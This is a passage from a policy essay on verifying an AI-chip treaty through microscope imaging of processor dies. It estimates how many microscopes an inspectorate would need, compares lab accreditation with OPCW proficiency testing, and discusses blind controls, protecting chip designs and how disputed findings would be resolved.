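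The many-beam option is the least certain. Baker and colleagues point to machines with about 260,000 beams, but these write patterns onto masks rather than take images. Microscopes with even a few dozen beams would make a large difference if they kept enough resolution.

Imaging only selected regions saves the most work, and it would suit a treaty that required a particular security circuit. Analysts could concentrate on that circuit, but they would also have to image its connections because, according to the same paper, the circuit might be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip. Al Hasan and colleagues propose a related shortcut, in which the microscope scans the whole area coarsely and then takes detailed images only where the first scan shows something of interest.

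Faster software would shorten the wait only a little, because most of the time goes to imaging. In the 2023 study, the microscope took 23 to 53 hours per chip and the detection programs took two to five. The Chaos Computer Club's *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about that study, adds that ordinary computers can do the analysis, but the imaging needs an advanced laboratory.

### How many microscopes a treaty would need

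A rough estimate of capacity comes from a simple formula:

instruments = samples per year × layers × hours per layer ÷ usable hours per instrument

The biggest uncertainty is how long a microscope takes to scan one layer. At the speed of the 2023 study's 28-nanometer scan, it needs about 37 hours per square millimeter. One layer of an 800-square-millimeter processor would then take about 30,000 hours, or more than three years of continuous work. The Florida group's 2022 goal, which was a target and not a measured result, implies 1.5 hours per square millimeter, or 1,200 hours for the same layer.

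Suppose each microscope works 6,000 hours a year, about two thirds of the time. For the quick identity check, inspectors take 2,360 samples a year from ten fabs and image one square millimeter of one layer of each. For the slower work, they take one sample per fab each quarter, or 40 a year, and image all 15 layers.

| Task | Samples per year | Area of each layer | Microscopes at the 2023 speed | Microscopes at the target speed |
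|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick identity check | 2,360 | 1 mm² | 15 | 1 |
| Security circuit only | 40 | 8 mm² | 30 | 2 |
| Whole processor | 40 | 800 mm² | 3,000 | 120 |

Even at the slower speed, the identity check looks practical. A well-funded inspectorate could afford fifteen microscopes, and 37 hours of imaging would leave most of a two-week holding period for transport and preparation. Imaging whole processors looks much less practical. If each microscope cost $2 million, 120 would cost $240 million and 3,000 would cost $6 billion, excluding staff.

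One correction would lower the whole-processor figures, and another would raise them. The upper wiring is much coarser, so it needs fewer pixels. If imaging time is inversely proportional to the square of the pitch, the Kirin 9030's 15 layers would take about as long as five of the finest ones. But leading AI chips have smaller features than a 28-nanometer chip. If analysts had to halve the width of each pixel, every layer would take four times as long, which would slightly more than cancel the saving. The estimate also leaves out sample preparation and repeated scans.

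Using separate copies of the chip for separate layers would shorten the wait for each result. At the target speed, one microscope would take about two years of continuous work to image all 15 layers of a large processor. Fifteen microscopes working on 15 dies could finish in 50 days, and 150 working on 150 dies in five. Using separate copies would not reduce the number of microscopes needed over a year, because the total area to image stays the same.

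Fifty days is too long to hold up every shipment, but it may be short enough if inspectors do the full analysis only once for each design. Dies printed from the same masks share any flaw in those masks, and a fab usually makes a successful processor for many months. Inspectors could fully image a die from the first lots, then use quick checks to confirm that later wafers match it. If the ten fabs introduced 20 new AI processors a year in total, this would take about 60 microscopes at the target speed, or 1,500 at the 2023 speed. An inspectorate should therefore measure how fast its microscopes work on a real AI processor before it promises to search for hidden changes.

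## Would rival states accept the laboratories' findings?

A government accused of cheating would want to know whether the analysts were competent and impartial. The inspectorate can test their competence with chips of known content. Impartiality is harder to test, because a laboratory could do excellent work all year and still cheat when its own government's interests were at stake, as the accredited anti-doping laboratory at the Sochi Winter Olympics did.

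### What accreditation certifies

Laboratories usually demonstrate their competence through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Specialists from an accreditation body assess how the laboratory works and check that it corrects any faults. Accreditation bodies recognize each other's work so that a result from one country is accepted in another. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) counted 116 signatories to this arrangement, representing 118 economies. Its successor took over on 1 January 2026, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026).

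The standard, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), also requires impartiality, but in a fairly weak sense. A laboratory may have conflicts of interest if they are resolved so that they do not affect its work. The drafters took this definition from another standard but deleted "independence" from the list of related terms. The laboratory must look for risks to its impartiality, including any from its owners or finances, and show how it reduces them.

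A laboratory can therefore be accredited even if its owner has a stake in the result. ILAC (2016) noted that manufacturers can use accreditation to show that their in-house laboratories test their products competently. In *ISO/IEC 17025;2017, Section 4.1 Impartiality and 4.2 Confidentiality*, a training presentation from an American accreditation body, Kramer (2024) advises that laboratory staff should not design or make the items they test "unless safeguards are in place". A fab's own failure-analysis laboratory could probably meet that condition.

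The confidentiality rules have a gap that matters more for chips than for most products. Staff must keep a customer's information confidential unless the law requires them to disclose it. The laboratory must then tell the customer what it released, unless the law forbids that too. A laboratory could therefore give its own government images of a rival's processor under a secret order and still comply with the standard.

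Accreditation also covers only the activities a laboratory has listed. A laboratory that can measure the thickness of a wiring layer has not shown that it can find ten altered cells among a million.

### How the OPCW chooses its laboratories

The chemical-weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, requires more than accreditation from laboratories that analyze real samples for it. A laboratory must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests and scored at least two A's and a B in its last three consecutive tests, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). After that, it normally has to take a test every calendar year. Samples from people, such as blood, need a separate designation with its own tests.

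The scoring rules date from the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). Laboratories have 15 days to identify chemicals that the organizers added to the samples. They must support each identification with at least two techniques and attach all their data. A laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses. It fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there.

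The tests are hard, even in a field with decades of practice. The OPCW (2025) and the OPCW (2026) published these grades for the two most recent rounds, each with seven added chemicals:

| Grade | Performance | April to August 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven | 2 | 12 |
| B | Identified six | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 3 | 2 |
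| F | Reported a false positive or missed the deadline | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 25 |

One of the laboratories that failed in 2025 correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that was not there. In an earlier test, three of 21 regular participants failed for the same reason (OPCW, 2022). Failing laboratories for a false positive makes sense for a treaty, since the error could lead to a false accusation against a state.

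In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, four of them suspended. Suspended laboratories receive no real samples but can do other work for the organization. Judging by the published grades, the four appear to be in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The laboratories in China, Russia and Iran got A's in all three of their most recent tests, and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got two A's and a B. The grades do not follow political lines, which is encouraging.

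The organizers also divide the work of running the tests among laboratories in different countries. In the first of the two rounds in the table, a Finnish laboratory prepared the samples and an American military laboratory evaluated the reports. In the second, a South Korean defense laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish laboratory evaluated the reports. Participants have two weeks to comment on their grades. Any laboratory that made an error must explain it in writing before it can take the next test.

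#### Controls that travel with real samples

A laboratory knows when it is taking a proficiency test and prepares for it. In Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, a Livermore scientist says the team gets "a little anxious" and starts preparing its instruments as the date approaches. A laboratory's grade therefore probably reflects its best work, which may be better than its ordinary work.

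Livermore's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains that for real samples, a designated laboratory receives three unlabeled containers holding the authentic sample, a control and a blank. Because the analysts do not know which container is which, they cannot simply report what the inspectorate seems to expect. The proficiency tests of the time were easier, since they labeled the blank.

Control samples can cause political trouble, though. Russia cited the chemical in one as evidence that a different poison had been used at Salisbury. A chip inspectorate should give both sides a sealed description of every control before the laboratory starts work. If anyone later misrepresented a control as a finding, the inspectorate could unseal the description to show that the sample was a control.

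### A proficiency test for chip laboratories

The international trial of the Cristallini method for sampling uranium hexafluoride has a good design to copy. *Qualification for Safeguards Purposes of UF6 Sampling using Alumina* (Esteban, Gautier and colleagues, 2017) reports results from seven laboratories. The trial used four reference materials whose isotopic composition was already known very precisely. Each laboratory was to receive 16 samples, with two of each material taken by the new method and two by the standard method. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the organizers assigned the tubes to laboratories at random, so that nobody could steer the best samples to a favored laboratory.

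The trial compared two ways of taking samples, and did not set out to grade laboratories. For most laboratories, the analysts calculated this statistic for each material:

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average result for a sampling method, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of measurements. A large t means the difference between the two methods is too big to be explained by ordinary scatter. Most comparisons found no significant difference. But two laboratories also used a technique five to ten times as precise, and they found differences of about 0.008 and 0.017 percent in two of the three materials they tested. These differences were far too small to matter for safeguards, and nobody could explain them. ASTM has since published the method as a standard practice.

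Several laboratories can agree about a chip because none of them has looked closely enough. A chip trial should therefore include at least one laboratory whose method detects much finer detail than the others', even if that method is too slow for routine work.

#### Sixteen dies for each laboratory

A chip trial could use the same numbers. Each laboratory would receive two altered and two unaltered dies of each of four small designs. The altered dies would carry ten known changes per design, some easy to find and some hard, and the laboratory would not be told how many dies were altered. It would have to give the position of every change it reported, so guessing would not help.

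If a laboratory found all 40 changes, the organizers could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than about 7 percent of changes of that kind. The test would measure false alarms less precisely, because only eight dies would be unaltered. A laboratory that flagged none of those eight could still wrongly flag as many as 31 percent of unaltered dies, at the same confidence level. At the speed of the Bochum team's 2023 search, one microscope would need about 25 days to image a square millimeter of one layer on each of the 16 dies. A laboratory with a single microscope working at that speed would miss the OPCW's 15-day deadline.

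A fab that prints several designs on one wafer could make the test dies, placing the original and its altered versions side by side. It is cheaper to plant the changes in the reference file, as the Bochum team did, and send it with a genuine die. Each planted change then creates a mismatch between the file and the die. The inspectorate could also do this with some real samples to measure how well the laboratory performs on the actual product.

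Such a scheme would take years to get working. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016 and was still running trial tests a decade later (OPCW, 2026). *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) puts the time to qualify one new laboratory for the nuclear network at two to five years.

#### Blind controls and suspension

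Once real inspections began, the inspectorate would mix blind controls with the samples. It could add 236 controls to the 2,360 quick identity checks made each year, half of them unaltered. If the laboratories raised no false alarms on those 118 unaltered controls, the inspectorate could be 95 percent confident that their combined false-alarm rate was below about 2.5 percent. There would be too few full analyses to estimate a rate this way. Four controls among 40 samples would reveal a very bad laboratory but would hardly distinguish a good one from an average one.

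Controls can also give some evidence of bias, provided the changes are equally hard to find in every state's dies. Suppose a laboratory finds 38 of 40 planted changes in dies from a rival state, but only 28 of 40 in dies from its own. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its own state's favor about once in 300 times. Both scores are needed to detect bias, since a laboratory that found 28 of 40 in every state's dies would be mediocre but would show no sign of favoring its own state.

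The suspension rules should be automatic, so that no government has to vote against a friend's laboratory:

- A laboratory that misses too many planted changes loses access to real samples until it has passed three tests in a row.
- If a laboratory reports a change and the referee finds nothing at that position, the inspectorate suspends it until it has explained the error.
- If a laboratory's errors consistently favor one state, it loses its designation, and other laboratories re-examine its past results using reserve dies.

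Punishing every false alarm could discourage analysts from reporting places on the die that they are unsure about. They should be able to mark a place as uncertain and ask for a second look without a penalty, as long as they do not mark too much of the die.

### Why a code can't hide where a chip came from

The IAEA and the OPCW can send samples under a code because the material usually reveals little about its origin. Uranium enriched to 4 percent, for example, could be fuel from many countries. A chip's pitches, by contrast, identify the manufacturing process, and its layout identifies the designer to anyone who has seen the company's other products. Designers sometimes print a name or part number in the top layer. Even if the inspectorate polished that away, the analysts would still need a reference design to compare the die with, and that would reveal the designer.

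Even laboratories can easily lose their anonymity. Esteban and colleagues referred to the participating laboratories by letter, but one chart label gives the initials of Argentina's atomic energy commission instead of "Laboratory A".

An analyst who recognizes a chip knows which state the result could hurt. Blind controls then work less well, because a convincing control has to look like the chips of the state that the laboratory might want to protect. Only that state's fabs can make such dies, and they could tell the laboratory which ones they had altered for the test. Planting changes in the reference file also fails if the operator secretly gives the laboratory the true file, because the analysts could then report every planted change and leave out the real one. Controls can therefore catch laboratories that are careless or cheat alone, but they protect poorly against a laboratory that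 works with the operator. To detect that kind of collusion, the inspectorate needs a second laboratory whose government would be glad to find a violation.

A code can still hide facts the analysts do not need, such as which lot the die came from, whether inspectors suspect the fab, whether the sample is a control, and what another laboratory has found. The inspectorate should also keep its choice of laboratory secret. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organization does not disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular investigation. This policy did not fully protect the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. Russia's foreign minister named it publicly in the Salisbury dispute, and US prosecutors later accused Russian intelligence officers of targeting it.

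### What it costs to protect the design

The failure of coding also exposes trade secrets, and both sides have designs to protect. *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Beijing had tightened its rules against copying. Such rules would do little for a foreign company whose design had leaked from a government laboratory. The laboratory's own procedures have to protect the designs, but each protective procedure makes a violation harder to find or prove.

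| Protection | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Image only agreed regions | The rest of the layout | Changes outside those regions go unnoticed |
| Return or destroy the remains and images under witness | The design, after the analysis | Nobody can repeat the analysis with a better method |
| Report only a match or a mismatch | The design, from everyone outside the laboratory | Outsiders cannot check the result |
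| Use laboratories in states without leading-edge fabs | The design, from its most likely copiers | Less experienced analysts may miss more |

**Agreed regions.** If the operator knows in advance which regions the laboratory will image, it can put a forbidden circuit somewhere else. The inspectorate should therefore choose the regions at random once the die is in the laboratory. If the laboratory images a random 5 percent of each die, it will have seen about 51 percent of the layout after 14 dies from the same masks. Its chance of detecting a small change in an unknown place is then at most about 51 percent.

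Several laboratories can divide the imaging so that none sees the whole design. Four laboratories could each image a different quarter of the die, but nobody would then check the quarter that went to a dishonest laboratory. Giving each quarter to two laboratories from rival blocs would fix this, though each laboratory would then see half of the design.

If the Bochum team had deleted its images after the 2023 search, nobody could have used them in 2026 to find the three changes it had missed. Stripping a die destroys most of it, so the images are the main evidence worth keeping. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt them with two keys, one for each side, and delete them in front of witnesses after an agreed number of years. The design will be less valuable by then, though still worth something to a competitor.

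A laboratory could report only "match" or "mismatch". This would keep the circuit out of the inspectorate's reports, but the laboratory's analysts would still see it unless software did the comparison. The OPCW does the opposite and requires laboratories to attach all the data behind an identification. A government that sees only the word "mismatch" can easily reject it. To address this, the laboratory could publish the one word and seal the full record. If it reported a mismatch, the two sides would open only the part of the record that showed the disputed area. A false "match" would be harder to catch because nothing would prompt anyone to open the record, but the inspectorate could open a few of these records at random.

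Laboratories in states without leading-edge fabs could analyse the samples. These states have less use for a stolen chip layout, though they could still pass it to an ally, and their laboratories have less experience. Suppose two such laboratories each find 80 percent of planted changes. If their misses are independent, together they find 96 percent, which may be as good as one expert laboratory that nobody trusts. The real figure would probably be lower, because the hardest changes are hard for every laboratory to find and the misses would overlap.

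I expect negotiators to combine these methods. Random regions and sealed records suit routine checks, while a credible suspicion would justify examining one die more fully.

### Where the ablest laboratories are

The best-known commercial laboratories are in North America and sell their findings to the chip industry. The strongest corporate laboratories belong to chipmakers. The United States and China would have trouble using either kind to verify a treaty between them, and one of these laboratories has already become a target.

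On 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List with 13 other foreign entities. The listing bars the company from trade and new investment in China, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). It also forbids people and organizations in China to deal with the company, in particular to send it data or sensitive information. A Chinese fab that gave TechInsights a die or a design file would presumably break this rule.

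The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the companies as a group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of "egregious statements concerning China", and of helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not specify which accusation applied to TechInsights. Tom's Hardware thought the main reason might be the firm's investigation of Huawei, since TechInsights is not a defense contractor. The timing fits this explanation, as the listing followed a report on Huawei's Ascend 910C processor, according to MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) described the company's "key role" in uncovering Huawei's secrets since 2023.

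The restrictions appear to remain in place. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce's addition to Unreliable Entity List including Exelis and TechInsights* records them as in force. China lifted or suspended some countermeasures a month later, but Akin Gump's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025) shows that these changes applied to American entities listed that March and April.

Any treaty laboratory could face the same pressure after an unwelcome finding, especially if it earned half its income from a state's chipmakers. The treaty should therefore forbid members from punishing a laboratory for treaty work, and the inspectorate should pay enough that the laboratory does not depend on the companies it examines. The treaty should also require laboratories to report only to the inspectorate. TechInsights reportedly told TSMC about its 2024 discovery before publishing it. That was reasonable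 for a commercial firm, but a similar warning from a treaty laboratory would give a cheating operator time to clear its stores.

A practical arrangement might use one laboratory from each rival bloc and a third in a state such as Switzerland, Finland or Singapore. All three states already have laboratories in the OPCW's network, but none of those laboratories takes chips apart for the OPCW, so the inspectorate would have to pay for equipment and training. The rival blocs' laboratories would mainly check each other's findings, and the third would help resolve disagreements.

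### Who would decide a disputed finding

Measured error rates would give the decision-makers something better than reputation to go on. Suppose one sampled die in 100 is forbidden, and that each laboratory detects 95 percent of forbidden dies and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. If one laboratory reports a violation, the probability that it is real is:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 49%

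A single finding from a very good laboratory would thus be about as likely to be wrong as right. The probability that it was right would rise to about 99 percent if a second laboratory independently agreed, and fall to about 5 percent if it disagreed. These figures hold only if the laboratories are honest and the dies are identical, so a disagreement should lead to an examination of the reserve dies rather than an acquittal.

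The referee would then photograph the disputed place on a reserve die, and I would have three examiners rule on what the photograph shows. Each side would name one, and the two sides would draw the third by lot from a list that both accepted before the first inspection, leaving out anyone from a laboratory that worked on the case. The examiners would answer only factual questions, such as whether the circuit is there and whether it differs from the declared design. They would decide by majority within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and publish any dissent.

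The inspectorate would decide whether those facts amount to a violation. An undeclared circuit, for example, might be a harmless design revision that the operator forgot to report. The accused state should be able to attach its comments to the inspectorate's report, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the state refused to release the reserve dies, the inspectorate should report that it was unable to verify compliance, as the IAEA can.

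Only governments can decide what to do about a violation. In a treaty with many members, a board of states would vote, and neither the accused state nor its accuser should have a veto. In a treaty between two powers, each government would judge for itself. The accused government might never accept the finding. Russia disputed the result in the Salisbury case even though it has two laboratories with top grades in the OPCW's network. But the tests, controls and examiners can make the finding credible to the states that have to decide how to respond.
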